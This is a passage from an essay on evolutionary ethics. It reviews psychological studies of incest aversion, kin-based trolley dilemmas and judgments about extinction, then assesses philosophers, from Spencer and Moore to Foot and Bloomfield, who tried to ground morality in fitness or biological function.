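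The mechanism can misfire. Some Chinese and Taiwanese families used to adopt a baby girl to raise as a future bride for their son. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these marriages had more divorces and fewer children than others, especially when the couple had lived together in the first three years of life. The couples weren't related, so their aversion left them with fewer descendants without preventing any inbreeding.

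Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2003), in *Does morality have a biological basis?*, asked whether the same cue affects moral judgement. They had 186 students in California rank 19 acts by other people from least to most wrong. The acts included smoking dope, child molestation, a man killing his wife, and consensual sex or marriage between a brother and sister. The students also reported how many years they had lived with each of their siblings.

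Students who had lived with an opposite-sex sibling ranked sibling incest about two places higher in wrongness than those who had one but had never lived with them (11.5 against 9.4 out of 19). The longer they had shared a home, the more wrong they thought it, with a correlation of 0.29. Relatedness made no difference once the team controlled for years spent together. Among the 13 students whose opposite-sex siblings were all adopted or step-siblings, the correlation between years together and wrongness was 0.61, even though they knew they weren't related. Years spent with a same-sex sibling had no effect, which makes it less likely that students from stable, traditional homes were just stricter about everything.

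Thirteen is a very small group, and a correlation of 0.29 leaves more than nine-tenths of the variation in the rankings unexplained. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* (Lespiau and Kaminski, 2016) also reports less clear results. Among 140 women recruited through the University of Toulouse, those who had lived longer with a sister judged incest more harshly, and the effect for brothers was borderline. Westermarck's mechanism gives no obvious reason for a sister to matter. If the California result is right, though, moral judgement can follow a cue that used to indicate kinship even when the person knows the cue is false. If the judgement contained the concept of fitness, or even of genetic kinship, that knowledge should have changed it.

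### Whether people know their reasons

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt made incest a standard test of whether people understand their own moral judgements. In interviews he and two colleagues wrote up in 2000, students heard about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who sleep together once on holiday. They use two kinds of contraception, enjoy the sex, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students said that what Julie and Mark did was wrong. When students gave a reason, such as the risk to a baby, the interviewer reminded them that the story ruled it out. Many ran out of reasons but didn't change their minds, and some said they just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this *moral dumbfounding*.

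People come closest to mentioning fitness when they object that the couple might have a baby, and even then they seem to be concerned about the child's health. If the students' judgement had depended on this concern, the contraception should have changed their answer. Lespiau and Kaminski used similar stories, in which the sex was always secret, consensual and safe, and varied how closely the couple were related. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how moral the act was, the average rating was 12 for a brother and sister, 15 for an aunt or uncle with a nephew or niece, and 29 for cousins. The ratings were lower where inbreeding would do more damage to a child, even though the precautions made a child very unlikely.

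Lespiau and Kaminski also had some women read about themselves, some about a brother or sister, and some about strangers. If moral judgement measured the cost to a woman's own fitness, she should have judged strangers most leniently. The women who read about strangers felt less negative emotion, but their moral ratings didn't differ reliably from the others'. Disgust can evidently change without a matching change in condemnation, at least in a sample of this size.

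Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman (2015) doubt that people are dumbfounded. In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark*, they asked participants whether they believed the story, and many did not. These participants thought that sleeping together would probably damage the siblings' relationship or hurt them in some other way, even though it did no harm in the story. Others held that incest is wrong in itself, harmful or not. After the researchers excluded everyone with either reason, hardly anyone who condemned the act was left.

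This is a fair criticism of the interviews. A student who says "they'll regret it" and is told that they won't may still sensibly believe that real siblings would. But people also readily agree with reasons that a researcher suggests to them. Cillian McHugh and colleagues later argued that a person's judgement rests on a reason only if she can state the reason unprompted and applies it consistently to other cases. By that standard, they found more dumbfounding than Royzman's team had.

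The dispute matters more to psychology than to the question of fitness. Haidt argues that people don't know why they condemn incest, while Royzman and colleagues argue that they do, and that their reasons are harm to the siblings and respect for a rule. Neither group of participants was worrying about gene copies. Interviews wouldn't reveal an unconscious concept of fitness, but the students with adoptive and step-siblings are some evidence against one.

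### From an aversion to a rule for everybody

In *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs*, Cofnas (2020) considers two difficulties for those who derive the incest taboo from people's sexual aversion to those they grew up with. The philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out that the taboo is instead on sex between siblings. Wolf, despite his evidence for the aversion, saw that a private inhibition doesn't automatically become a prohibition on others. A woman who feels no attraction to her brother, for example, doesn't usually conclude that nobody should marry him.

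Lieberman and colleagues suggest two ways to bridge the gap. The first is that most of the people anybody could influence in the small groups in which humans evolved were relatives, so it would have been useful to stop them from inbreeding too. Antfolk, Lieberman and Santtila (2012) develop this idea in *Fitness Costs Predict Inbreeding Aversion Irrespective of Self-Involvement*, arguing that an inbred child imposes costs on the couple's biological relatives as well as on the couple. The second is that people imagine themselves in the place of the brother or sister and feel some of the disgust they would feel there, just as they feel sick watching somebody eat something foul.

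The argument from relatives gives a person a reason to interfere with her cousins but not to condemn strangers on holiday. Empathy extends to strangers, but it would also lead people to condemn many things they find disgusting but don't consider immoral, such as a stranger's taste in food. That leaves unexplained why people turn disgust into a rule in one case and treat it as a matter of taste in the other.

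The California rankings have the same limitation. They help explain why some students thought incest was worse than others did, but students who had never lived with their opposite-sex sibling still placed it at about the middle of a list that included murder. Most of their disapproval must have come from something other than living with a sibling. The biologist E. O. Wilson accepted that some cultures may have noticed the effects of inbreeding on children and banned it for that reason, although he thought the taboo usually grew out of the aversion.

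Cofnas rejects Westermarck's account of the taboo. He believes that evolution influences morality mostly by shaping people's ordinary desires, and that people then enforce rules they think serve their interests. Which rules are adopted depends largely on who has the power to impose them. On this account, a community can forbid theft without an inherited intuition about it, as long as a majority want to keep their belongings. Cofnas allows that a few very general rules, such as one against indiscriminate violence within the group, may have been enforced for so long that people evolved a readiness to learn them.

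If he is right, an experiment that finds a moral judgement in line with fitness doesn't show that the judgement evolved to serve it. The rule behind it may be a compromise among people who wanted safety, property and healthy children.

### Killing a stranger to save five brothers

People can obey most moral rules without having to choose between the rule and helping their relatives. In *Hamilton vs. Kant* (2012), Robert Kurzban, Peter DeScioli and Fein studied a case where the two conflict. They asked 1,290 people whether they would kill one person to save five, and varied whether the people involved were strangers, friends or brothers. The title refers to Hamilton's theory of kin selection and to the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that some acts are wrong whatever good they do.

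One study tested the idea that a rule such as "do not kill" is a mental shortcut for protecting the people we evolved to help. If it is, people should follow it most strictly with brothers and friends. Instead, people were more willing to kill one brother to save five brothers, or one friend to save five friends, than to kill one stranger to save five strangers. This doesn't contradict the farmers' market experiment, in which people spared relatives, because the five people on the main track in that experiment were not relatives.

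The result fits a direct concern for relatives. If each brother's life counts as one unit of fitness, killing one to save five preserves four more brothers, each related to you by 0.5, for a gain of two units. Killing one stranger to save other strangers gains nothing. But kin selection doesn't explain why people refuse to kill strangers. A defender of the shortcut theory could answer that people fall back on shortcuts when they have little at stake and think about consequences when their brothers are in danger. Kurzban and his colleagues conclude instead that the rule against killing comes from something other than kin selection or the exchange of favours.

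The version of the footbridge dilemma that is hardest to reconcile with the view that people maximise fitness asks whether you would push a stranger to his death to save five of your brothers. Each brother has a relatedness of 0.5, so saving five gains 2.5 units, and the stranger's death subtracts nothing. *Refusal of Killing a Stranger to Save Five Brothers* (Oda, 2013) reports that 43.6% of the 94 people Kurzban's team recruited through an American website that pays people for small tasks would refuse. Oda put the same question on paper to 115 Japanese undergraduates in classrooms, and almost the same share, 43.5%, refused.

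Here people do condemn an act that would apparently raise their own fitness. In the original group, 85% said that pushing was wrong and 66% said that *not* pushing was wrong, so at least half thought both were wrong. At least 39 of the 94 would have pushed the stranger even though they believed it was wrong. And 73% wanted somebody else on the bridge to do the pushing, including at least 16 of the 41 who would not do it themselves, who cared about their brothers but were unwilling to do the killing.

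Kurzban and DeScioli explain this by the need for bystanders to take the same side in a quarrel, since a split between them could turn it into a larger fight. *More on evolutionary psychology and morality* (2014), a blogger's account of a talk by Kurzban, gives the example of a house of ten people in which Adam eats Bob's lunch. If the other eight all side against whoever broke a known rule, the dispute ends quickly. The rule has to concern something everyone can see, such as taking food or pushing a man off a bridge. Having everyone apply the same rule matters more than whether that rule produces the best outcome. In their account, conscience protects people from ending up on the losing side.

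Oda found some support for this. More than two-thirds of his students expected people in general to think that pushing was wrong, whether or not they themselves would push. Even those who would push didn't prefer a person who pushed, and they expected others to prefer one who refused. But students also tended to assume that others would do as they would, so some of their predictions may only reflect their own answers.

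The explanation also complicates the claim that these judgements conflict with fitness. The sum of 2.5 units leaves out the stranger's family, who may want revenge, and the neighbours, who may drive a killer out. A man who lost five brothers but kept his place in the group might have left more descendants than one who saved them and became an outcast. We can't tell from the answers which man usually left more, but they do show that a rule against killing can outweigh the wish to help one's relatives. So even if selection favoured people who followed such rules, it did not make helping kin their overriding aim.

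Both experiments also rely on what people say they would do. The blogger would bet that in real life most people would kill one stranger to save their close family. That may well be true, but it would not explain why at least 39 people in the original group said they would push and still called it wrong.

### How bad people think extinction would be

The experiments with relatives concern a few lives at a time, but Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked about everybody's descendants. They adapted a question from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which compares three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everybody. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and the question is whether the difference is greater between the first and second or between the second and third.

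If only deaths count, the difference between no catastrophe and one that kills 80% of people is greater than the difference between that catastrophe and extinction. In a world of eight billion people, the first is 6.4 billion deaths and the second is 1.6 billion. The second difference is greater if descendants count too, because the survivors of the lesser catastrophe could repopulate the world. The contrast is even stronger if success means a larger share of the next generation, since killing 80% of people at random would leave each family's expected share the same, whereas extinction would end every family line.

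Only about a quarter of the participants who read the basic version thought that the step to extinction was the greater difference. The others didn't see the loss of all later generations as much worse than the deaths of most people now alive, though most people in the research said that humanity should prevent extinction.

The answers changed a good deal with the scenario. A little under half of participants thought extinction was uniquely bad when the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people, or when it sterilised people without killing them. The share rose to about half when the researchers spelled out that humanity would either recover and go on for a very long time or never exist again. It was about three-quarters when they added that the survivors' descendants would build a much better world, without war or suffering.

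Schubert and colleagues infer that people concentrate on the immediate deaths and suffering. The sterilisation version supports this, because it removes most of the suffering. It is also the closest version to a pure question about reproduction, yet about half of the participants still didn't treat the end of all reproduction as the greater loss. The rise from about half to about three-quarters came from making the future good, with no war, since the earlier version had already made it long. Many people therefore care whether humanity continues, but how much they care depends on what life would be like, which would not be so if they wanted only descendants.

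### Two conclusions from the same answers

Somebody who believes that fitness is valuable can accept all these results and conclude that moral intuitions miss something that matters. Intuitions do miss other things. In the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues found that people would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil as to save 200,000. Few of those people would say that the other 198,000 birds were worthless if they saw both numbers together. Similarly, many people in the extinction study gave a different answer when somebody mentioned the future. There is no obvious reason to expect intuitions that evolved to settle everyday disputes to be reliable about the next million years.

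The opposite conclusion is that people do not value fitness. Their moral intuitions also don't respond to how many hairs a person has, and nobody takes this as a sign that they are missing something important. When kinship affects people's judgments, they seem to be responding to whom they love or grew up with. They explain their judgments by talking about harm, and when they have to choose, many put a rule ahead of saving five brothers. If people valued fitness in its own right, one would expect it to affect their judgments in some way that love, harm and rules do not explain.

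This second conclusion is better supported as an account of what moves people. The comparison with the birds is weaker than it looks, because the people who undervalued 200,000 birds already cared about birds and only failed to scale that concern to the number of birds. None of the experiments has shown that people value gene copies in small cases and forget to in large ones. The change of mind about extinction comes closest, but the participants may have been thinking of all the good lives that would never happen, which is a concern for wellbeing.

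It doesn't follow that fitness has no value. That conclusion assumes that nothing matters unless people's intuitions respond to it, which is doubtful, since the suffering of slaves mattered even when their owners had clear consciences. But the claim that intuitions overlook the value of fitness assumes that it has value, and the experiments provide no independent measure of value to check people's answers against. Debunking arguments, which hold that an evolutionary origin makes a moral belief unjustified, might weaken trust in the intuitions, but they would not show that fitness should replace them.

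Better experiments could narrow the disagreement. Researchers could tell the students who had grown up with step-siblings why they probably object to incest so strongly, and ask whether they still object when the couple are not related. They could tell the people who refused to push the stranger how many nephews and nieces they had given up. Some might change their minds, which would be good evidence of what they value on reflection. But if none of them did, a person who thinks that spreading genes is good whether or not anyone cares about it would conclude that they were all making the same mistake.

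## Arguments for making fitness the standard of the good

Since soon after Darwin, philosophers and biologists have looked for a reason to think that spreading genes is good whether or not anyone cares about it. Hardly any have argued that people should have as many descendants as possible. Most have tried to derive a standard of good conduct from what evolution favours, or from the functions that selection gave to human bodies and minds.

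### Spencer, Stephen and Sidgwick on life and pleasure

In *Good and Bad Conduct*, a chapter of *The Data of Ethics* (1879), Herbert Spencer observed that "good" ordinarily means well adapted to an end, as when we call a knife good because it cuts or an umbrella bad because it lets in the rain. He thought that good conduct likewise achieves its ends, which he took to be preserving one's own life, bringing up children, and helping other people live fully. He believed that evolution moves towards longer and fuller life in all three respects, and concluded that good conduct is the more evolved kind. His standard was quite different from fitness in the modern sense, because he wanted parents to raise only as many children as were needed, and to raise them well.

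Spencer then asked what justifies calling an act good because it preserves life. He argued that somebody who thinks life is a misfortune ought to condemn whatever prolongs it. He thought optimists and pessimists both judge whether life is worth preserving by whether it brings more pleasure than pain. He agreed with this standard, and concluded that "the good is universally the pleasurable". He doubted that anybody would count theft as a crime if having your pocket picked brought you joy and improved your prospects. Spencer, the best-known Victorian advocate of evolutionary ethics, therefore treated survival as a means to pleasure.

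Spencer connected pleasure with survival through an argument about selection. Pleasure is a feeling a creature tries to keep, and pain is one it tries to get rid of. A species that enjoyed what harmed it and hated what helped it would soon die out, so the species that survive must, on average, enjoy what preserves them. Spencer recognized that drunkards and gamblers enjoy what harms them. He blamed such exceptions on the change from wandering in forests to living in towns, which biologists would now call a mismatch, and he expected human feelings to adapt eventually.

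The philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that aiming at survival was a poor way to pursue happiness. In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick (1907) pointed out that pleasure and survival go together only "on average", which allows many exceptions. A species can survive with some harmful pleasures if it has enough other advantages. People can also enjoy things that make no difference to their survival, especially if they are rich enough to have food and shelter anyway. Sidgwick knew of no evidence that a cultivated man with many keen pleasures lives longer than a man with a dull routine.

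Leslie Stephen went further than Spencer and gave up happiness as the standard. In *The Science of Ethics* (1882), he describes how he started as an orthodox follower of the utilitarian John Stuart Mill and valued Darwin mainly for providing new arguments against Mill's opponents. He gradually came to think that evolution required a change in utilitarianism itself. In his theory, moral rules state roughly what a society needs to stay healthy and vigorous, and courage, temperance and truthfulness are virtues because societies whose members lack them are weak. He argued that conduct that gives pleasure and conduct that preserves life must tend to coincide, but he also recognised that an instinct essential to the race may harm the individual who has it, as when a soldier dies young because of the courage that helps save his country.

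The Spectator's review, *Mr. Leslie Stephen's "Science of Ethics"* (1882), objected that this theory is useful only if people can judge what makes a society healthy better than they can judge what is right. The reviewer thought people were better at judging what is right. Most people can tell that it is wrong to execute an innocent man to calm a mob, but few could work out how the execution would affect their society's health over the next century.

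Sidgwick's deeper objection is that nobody really thinks it desirable for human organisms merely to exist, even for ever. He held that people value human survival only because they assume that the lives will be, on the whole, worth having for those who live them. There are billions of farmed chickens, and their species is in no danger, but someone who believes that most of them suffer all their lives will not think it good that there are so many.

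Spencer could accept this, since he had said much the same. It is a serious problem for Stephen, whose best answer is that a society of miserable people would not stay healthy for long. That is probably true of extreme misery. But suppose two societies are equally strong and equally likely to last, and people in the second also have music, jokes and evenings with friends. If health is the standard, neither society is better, but most people would say the second is.

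### Huxley's gardener and Moore's open question

The biologist T. H. Huxley had fiercely defended Darwin, but in an 1893 lecture at Oxford, "Evolution and Ethics", he rejected the idea that evolution shows people how to live. He argued that a thief follows nature as much as a philanthropist does, because both act on tendencies that evolved. "Fittest" means best suited to the conditions, even though it sounds like "best". If the northern hemisphere became cold enough, Huxley said, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. He thought that societies make moral progress by fighting the process that produced them. In an essay he added a year later, he compared this to a gardener keeping alive plants that weeds would otherwise replace.

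Huxley's critics argued that if people's sympathy and sense of justice evolved too, then morality is also part of nature, and what Huxley saw as a fight against nature is a fight between some evolved tendencies and others. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't support making fitness the standard. If the impulse to help a stranger and the impulse to rob him both evolved, knowing that they did doesn't help anyone choose between them.

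Ten years later, in *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore gave an argument that many people still think disposed of evolutionary ethics altogether. Suppose that "good" simply means "promotes fitness". Then the question "This promotes fitness, but is it good?" would mean "This promotes fitness, but does it promote fitness?", and nobody who understood the words would need to ask it. But people do ask the first question, and they can disagree about the answer. Moore called such questions open, and concluded that "good" does not mean "promotes fitness". He called the mistake of defining goodness as some other property the *naturalistic fallacy*. (People often use this name for a different mistake, pointed out by Hume, of moving from claims about how things are to claims about how they ought to be without justifying the step.)

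Moore's argument works against anyone who says that fitness is valuable by definition, but it doesn't show that fitness is not good. Moore thought that ethics should discover what properties all good things share besides being good, and someone could answer that they all promote fitness. This claim about the world would need evidence or argument, but it would not be a fallacy.

The argument also doesn't rule out that goodness and some natural property are the same thing under two names. In 1700, someone who understood the word "water" and had been told what hydrogen and oxygen were could still have sensibly asked whether water was made of them, even though it was. Since the 1970s, many philosophers have thought that moral words could work the same way.

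Moore's open question argument doesn't support making wellbeing the standard either. "This is pleasant, but is it good?" is as open a question as the one about fitness, and Moore used the argument against hedonists as much as against Spencer. Felis, in *Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory* (2009), notes that Moore admitted in 1932 that his supposed proofs were fallacious. Felis still thinks the open question is useful for exposing obviously wrong definitions and for revealing doubts a person already has for other reasons.

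Moore believed that people can know what is good in itself only by intuition. If he was right, the case for fitness is weak, because people's moral intuitions seem to respond to it almost entirely through love, harm and rules. Defenders of fitness therefore need an argument that doesn't depend on intuition.

### Wilson, Richards and Vidal

In the last chapter of *On Human Nature* (1978), E. O. Wilson suggested that people who understood their biology would adopt the survival of human genes in a common pool over generations as a first cardinal value. He reasoned that sexual reproduction soon mixes each family's genes with everyone else's, so it makes little sense to care about preserving your own genetic line. Each parent passes on half of his or her genes, so a person gets on average less than a thousandth of her DNA from any one ancestor ten generations back.

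This argument works better as an objection to family pride than as a case for valuing the gene pool. It gives someone who cares about the distant future of her genes a reason to care about humanity as a whole, but not someone who never cared about her genes and only wants her grandchildren to be happy.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher tested Wilson's value, the survival of the gene pool, with a case in which humanity will survive a catastrophe only if a man and a woman have children, and the woman refuses. If nothing matters more than the gene pool, the man may use force. Wilson could answer that he also proposed genetic diversity and universal human rights as cardinal values. He gave a biological reason for rights, arguing that human beings, as mammals, put themselves and their close relatives first and cooperate somewhat grudgingly, so they will always resent a society that ignores their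 individual claims. He thought an intelligent ant would find individual freedom evil. But with several cardinal values, people have to decide which comes first when they conflict. If they decide that the woman may refuse, they have put something above the survival of the gene pool, and it is hard to see how they could have derived that ranking from biology.

Robert Richards, a historian and philosopher of science, offered a more careful argument in "A Defense of Evolutionary Ethics" (1986). He claimed that selection among families and groups has disposed human beings to act for the good of their community, and that this is what people mean by acting morally. He concluded that human beings ought to act this way. He answered the charge that this moves illegitimately from "is" to "ought" by pointing to other cases in which people make the same move, such as saying that there ought to be thunder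 because lightning has struck nearby.

But "ought" in the case of thunder only means that we should expect it. In that sense a jealous man ought to spy on his wife, since evolution probably disposed some men to do so. Richards could reply that spying isn't what people mean by morality, whereas helping the community is. This answers the objection, but then only his second premise, a claim about what a word means, separates good dispositions from bad ones. Evolution explains why people can be moral and often want to be. Richards also argued that justification has to stop somewhere in every moral theory, and that other philosophers too end up appealing to what people in fact recognise as right. He may well be correct, but people recognise kindness and fairness far more readily than success in spreading genes. In any case, he defended the good of the community as the standard, not fitness. He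 thought that an act is altruistic if the person intends to help, whatever the act does for that person's genes.

The philosopher Clément Vidal comes closer to valuing fitness itself. In *The Beginning and the End* (2013), he calls fitness "tautologically a good value, because it implies survival", and defines a system's fitness as the number of its members in the future divided by the number in the present. He also quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that people would eventually call self-defeating behaviour foolish and not ethical. The economist Robin Hanson has likewise argued that values that ignore fitness will not last.

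What is fit in this sense survives by definition, but it doesn't follow that its survival is good. After thirty rounds of division, a single cancer cell becomes a tumour of about a billion cells. Its fitness is enormous by Vidal's measure, even though the tumour may be killing the patient. Vidal recognises part of this problem. He says that anyone who appeals to fitness has to state whether they mean the fitness of cells, organs, individuals or groups, and how long these are supposed to survive. He holds that the ultimate good is for the evolutionary process to continue for ever. But evolution could continue for ever among bacteria, or among creatures whose lives were mostly painful.

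Vidal also argues that nobody can avoid the naturalistic fallacy, by which he means Hume's is-ought problem, and that people should try to commit it well. His bad example is Spencer's claim from 1851 that laws to protect the poor interfere with a natural process that purifies society. His good example is the argument that humans need biodiversity and should therefore promote it. The second argument sounds better because people silently add the premise that it is good for humans to get what they need. Few people would accept that smallpox should be preserved because the virus needs human hosts.

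Vidal concedes that evolutionary values, such as a balance between competition and cooperation, are more means than ends, because they help people adapt to any circumstances and for any purpose. To supply ends, he adds a notion of progress that includes growing rationality and declining violence. He also accepts that people are free to choose against survival and reproduction, and suggests that euthanasia and abortion may be ethical if they contribute to social progress.

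Felis tries to keep fitness as an end by arguing that what is valuable *to* a particular organism is whatever benefits its fitness. Kin selection and the exchange of favours then extend what is valuable to a person to include the good of relatives and friends, and cultural evolution extends it, in a certain respect, to every other human being. This gives a recognisable morality, but its starting point is doubtful. By this standard, every one of the 300 births benefited the man whose sperm a fertility clinic secretly used. If he were furious when he found out, it would be odd to insist that he had benefited.

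### What a good life might have in common with a good heart

Another argument starts from the function of organs and doesn't claim that fitness is good in itself. A heart is good if it pumps blood steadily, whatever anyone's tastes, and hearts exist because the hearts of ancestors kept blood moving. Perhaps a good human life is likewise one in which a person does well what humans evolved to do.

Bloomfield (2023), in *Function, Fitness, Flourishing*, begins with the claim that a thing with a function ought to perform it. A heart is not doing what it ought to during a heart attack, nor is someone who believes what he wishes were true, nor are parents who neglect their children. Bloomfield thinks that the same kind of "ought" applies in each case, and that biology can explain it, because saying that something has a function means saying that it is there to do something.

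If so, there is no general barrier between "is" and "ought". Bloomfield borrows the philosopher A. N. Prior's example that "he is a sea captain" implies that he ought to do whatever a sea captain ought to do. In the same way, "this is a heart" implies that it ought to do whatever a heart ought to do.

The inference is valid, but it doesn't establish as much as Bloomfield needs. It follows equally from "he is a hired killer" that he ought to do whatever a hired killer ought to do, such as aim carefully, yet he also ought to stop being a hired killer. Unlike a heart, a person can step back from a role and ask whether to continue in it. Bloomfield would say that parenthood differs from a job because it is natural rather than conventional. This makes parenthood harder to escape, but neglect is surely wrong because it hurts the child.

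Biologists understand a trait's function as what it contributes to an organism's fitness. Bloomfield relies on the *propensity theory*, which treats fitness as an organism's ability to survive and reproduce, rather than whether it actually does so. If one of two identical twins is struck by lightning before having any children, that twin was unlucky but just as fit as the other. Bloomfield also describes a custom in parts of Mexico by which the youngest daughter was expected to stay unmarried and look after her parents. These daughters had no children, but on average they were as capable of having them as their sisters, so on this theory they were just as fit.

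Even so, Bloomfield bases his definition of a good life on the functions that a whole animal performs, not on its fitness. These functions include finding food, sleeping, finding its way home, mating and caring for its young, but not the functions of individual organs. Each species performs them in its own way, and an animal flourishes if it has developed, to a high degree, the abilities its kind uses to perform them in the environments normal for that kind. A sterile drone bee or a mule has a fitness of zero but can still flourish, and so can an infertile person.

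Bloomfield suggests that in human beings these abilities are largely the four virtues of ancient Greek ethics. People inherited an instinct to fight, flee or freeze in danger, and courage lets them manage it well. Temperance does the same for appetites and emotions, and justice for dealings with other people. Wisdom guides all three. People inherit the ability to become courageous but have to practise, just as they inherit the ability to learn a language but have to learn English, so the virtues themselves are not adaptations. He adds that brave, even-tempered, fair and wise people probably make the best parents, and that a species whose members flourished in ways that made them bad parents would die out.

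That last argument sets only a loose limit. Selection requires that enough people raise enough children, and many moderately selfish and cowardly people have done so.

### Foot's lioness and the choice to have no children

The philosopher Philippa Foot also thought that a good human being is good in much the same sense as a good oak or a good wolf, but she meant something different by "function". In *Natural Goodness* (2001), she drew on Michael Thompson's work on how people describe living things. "The lioness teaches her cubs to hunt" is true even though some lionesses don't, because it describes how lions live. A lioness who fails to teach her cubs is defective in that respect. For Foot, a trait has a function if it plays a part in the life of the species as its members live now. She explicitly distinguished this from a biological adaptation, which is defined by how the trait came about.

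The two notions can apply to different traits. A liking for sugar is an adaptation, but in Foot's sense it may have little function in a city full of bakeries, or may even be a defect. Keeping promises has a clear function in her sense, because people depend on being able to trust one another, and it would have that function even if no gene for promise-keeping had ever spread.

Foot accepted that being unable to have children is a defect in a human being, but she denied that choosing not to have them is, since a person's work may give her good reason to give up family life. She took this to show that human good differs from the good of plants and animals, because humans can ask whether to follow their natural desires. Bloomfield, who prefers to treat humans as one more species of ape, thinks Foot gave up on biology too quickly. On the propensity theory, a woman who chooses to have no children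 has not lost any fitness, so her choice does not conflict with a biological standard of the good.

Bloomfield is right about the theory of fitness, but his reply works because he judges people by what they are able to do. Suppose a woman has an excellent capacity for motherhood and decides never to use it. If her functions set the standard for her life, one might expect using them to matter too, just as a heart that could pump but doesn't is no good. It seems natural to explain why she may leave this capacity unused by saying, with Foot, that she has reasons of her own. The difficulty for Foot is that if practical reason can overrule what is natural for the species, comparing people with oaks and wolves settles very little about how anyone should live.

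### Violence that once spread genes

Both theories have to deal with natural functions that people wouldn't want to call good. When a male lion takes over a pride, he often kills the cubs, which makes their mothers fertile again sooner. This behaviour is typical of lions and spreads the male's genes, so a lion who spared the cubs would apparently be a worse lion. Elijah Millgram, a critic of Thompson and Foot, argues that selection has also left human beings with tendencies towards infanticide, rape and domination in some circumstances. If he is right, a standard based on human functions might recommend these acts.

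Evolutionary psychologists disagree about which of these tendencies are adaptations and which are by-products, and Bloomfield doubts some of the examples. But he grants the point for the sake of argument and gives three answers, the first of which is that conditions have changed. According to the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy, mothers who could not care for a newborn have often abandoned it, and in the worst circumstances have killed it. Today, hardly any mothers who have other options do this. Anger may likewise have evolved to ward off danger. When a man comes home from a bad day at work and shouts at his children, there is no danger, and Bloomfield counts his anger as a malfunction.

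This is reasonable to say about the angry father, but it is less comforting when applied to a raider in the distant past whose violence worked exactly as it had for his ancestors. If using a trait in the wrong conditions is a malfunction, then the raider's violence, used in the right conditions, should count as proper functioning.

Bloomfield's second answer is that such acts always did some harm to the people who committed them or to their children. He says that mothers who killed their babies probably felt terrible remorse, and that men who raped in war left behind children who suffered for want of a father and so were less likely to have children themselves. Slavery harmed slave owners as well as slaves, as the former slave Frederick Douglass observed. These claims may often be true, but they make the wrongness of rape depend on how the children turned out. A conqueror could defend his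 rapes by pointing out that his many sons all became princes. Bloomfield would plainly reject that defence, since he says that rape is always wrong and that no other conclusion is acceptable. Almost everyone will agree with him, but their agreement doesn't rest on facts about function.

Bloomfield's third answer is the most promising. Selection requires only that creatures survive and reproduce, while flourishing requires them to perform their functions excellently. Human beings are capable of much more than the minimum, so the fact that cruelty was once good enough for reproduction doesn't make it part of the best human life. The philosopher Gary Watson had asked why anybody should prefer such a life to a gangster's. Bloomfield expects the saint's life to prove better, but says that if the best evidence showed that a gangster's life is the best a human being can have, then Al Capone should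 replace Socrates as a moral example.

This is admirably honest, but it is unclear what evidence would settle the question. If researchers counted how well each man solved the problems of finding food, shelter, mates and allies, a successful gangster might score higher than Socrates, whose fellow citizens put him to death. If they counted fairness as part of solving those problems well, the gangster would lose, but only because they had assumed that justice is part of a good life. Finding out which man was happier or more at peace with himself would be a proper test, but it would use wellbeing as the measure.

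Thomas Jefferson wrote that all men are created equal while owning slaves. Bloomfield argues that he would have been better off freeing them, selling his estate and living more modestly in Boston, because his life would no longer have conflicted with his principles. That may be true, but the argument depends on Jefferson's having had those principles. A slave owner who sincerely believed in slavery would not have had this conflict. Bloomfield replies that there are facts about what is good, and that it is bad for a person to honour what is bad by mistake. (He intends the whole theory as an answer to Sharon Street, who argues that evolution gives us reason to doubt that we could know such facts.) His reply may be correct, but we can't tell from the slave owner's functions which of his beliefs are mistaken.

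### Working well and having a good life

In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard distinguishes two senses in which something can be good for a thing, functional and final. Oil is functionally good for a car because it keeps the engine running, but a lack of oil is a problem only for the car's owner. An animal also needs certain things to keep functioning, but it experiences its own condition. It feels hunger and fear, enjoys food and warmth, and acts on these feelings. Things can therefore be good or bad in the final sense for an animal, from its own point of view, but not for a car or a heart.

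Fitness and subjective wellbeing usually go together, since most animals feel better when they are fed and uninjured. The clearest exceptions involve reproduction. In most species of octopus, a mother guards her eggs without eating and dies at about the time they hatch. She does very well by the standard of fitness, but it is much less obvious that starving to death is good for her.

The two standards also differ on feelings. By the functional standard, nothing has gone wrong when the false alarms Nesse describes frighten someone for no reason, or when the hedonic treadmill returns her to her usual level of happiness. Yet a person offered a safe way to have fewer false alarms would probably accept at once, and she would not be mistaken about what is good for her.

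Defenders of the functional standard have two good replies. One is that people's feelings can be wrong about how well they are doing. A heroin addict may experience the next dose as the best thing in the world, and a man with an early, painless cancer may feel marvellous, but both are in trouble because they are functioning badly. The other is that Bloomfield's standard concerns whole animals and includes managing emotions well, so a person who was constantly frightened, or who could take no pleasure in anything, would not be flourishing.

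The second reply brings the functional standard closer to Korsgaard's, but it doesn't settle why fear should be managed. Selection would favour managing it so as to leave more descendants, and the frightened person wants to manage it so as to have a better life. The first reply is right that feelings at one moment are a poor guide. But the addict is likely to suffer later and to lose things he cares about, and the man with cancer will probably lose years that he wants. One doesn't need to mention what their organs evolved to do to explain why this is bad for them. (Korsgaard's distinction doesn't show that only feelings matter, either. The man may want those years to finish a book or to see his daughter grow up.)

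A clearer test is a failure of function that does a person no other harm. Suppose a woman has never wanted children, and learns at sixty that she could never have had any. Part of her body did not do what it was selected to do, and Foot would call this a defect. Another woman with the same condition, who spent her thirties hoping to become pregnant, has suffered a great loss. If function determined how well a life goes, the condition should have been a misfortune for both women.

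## Whether an evolutionary origin undermines the values people hold

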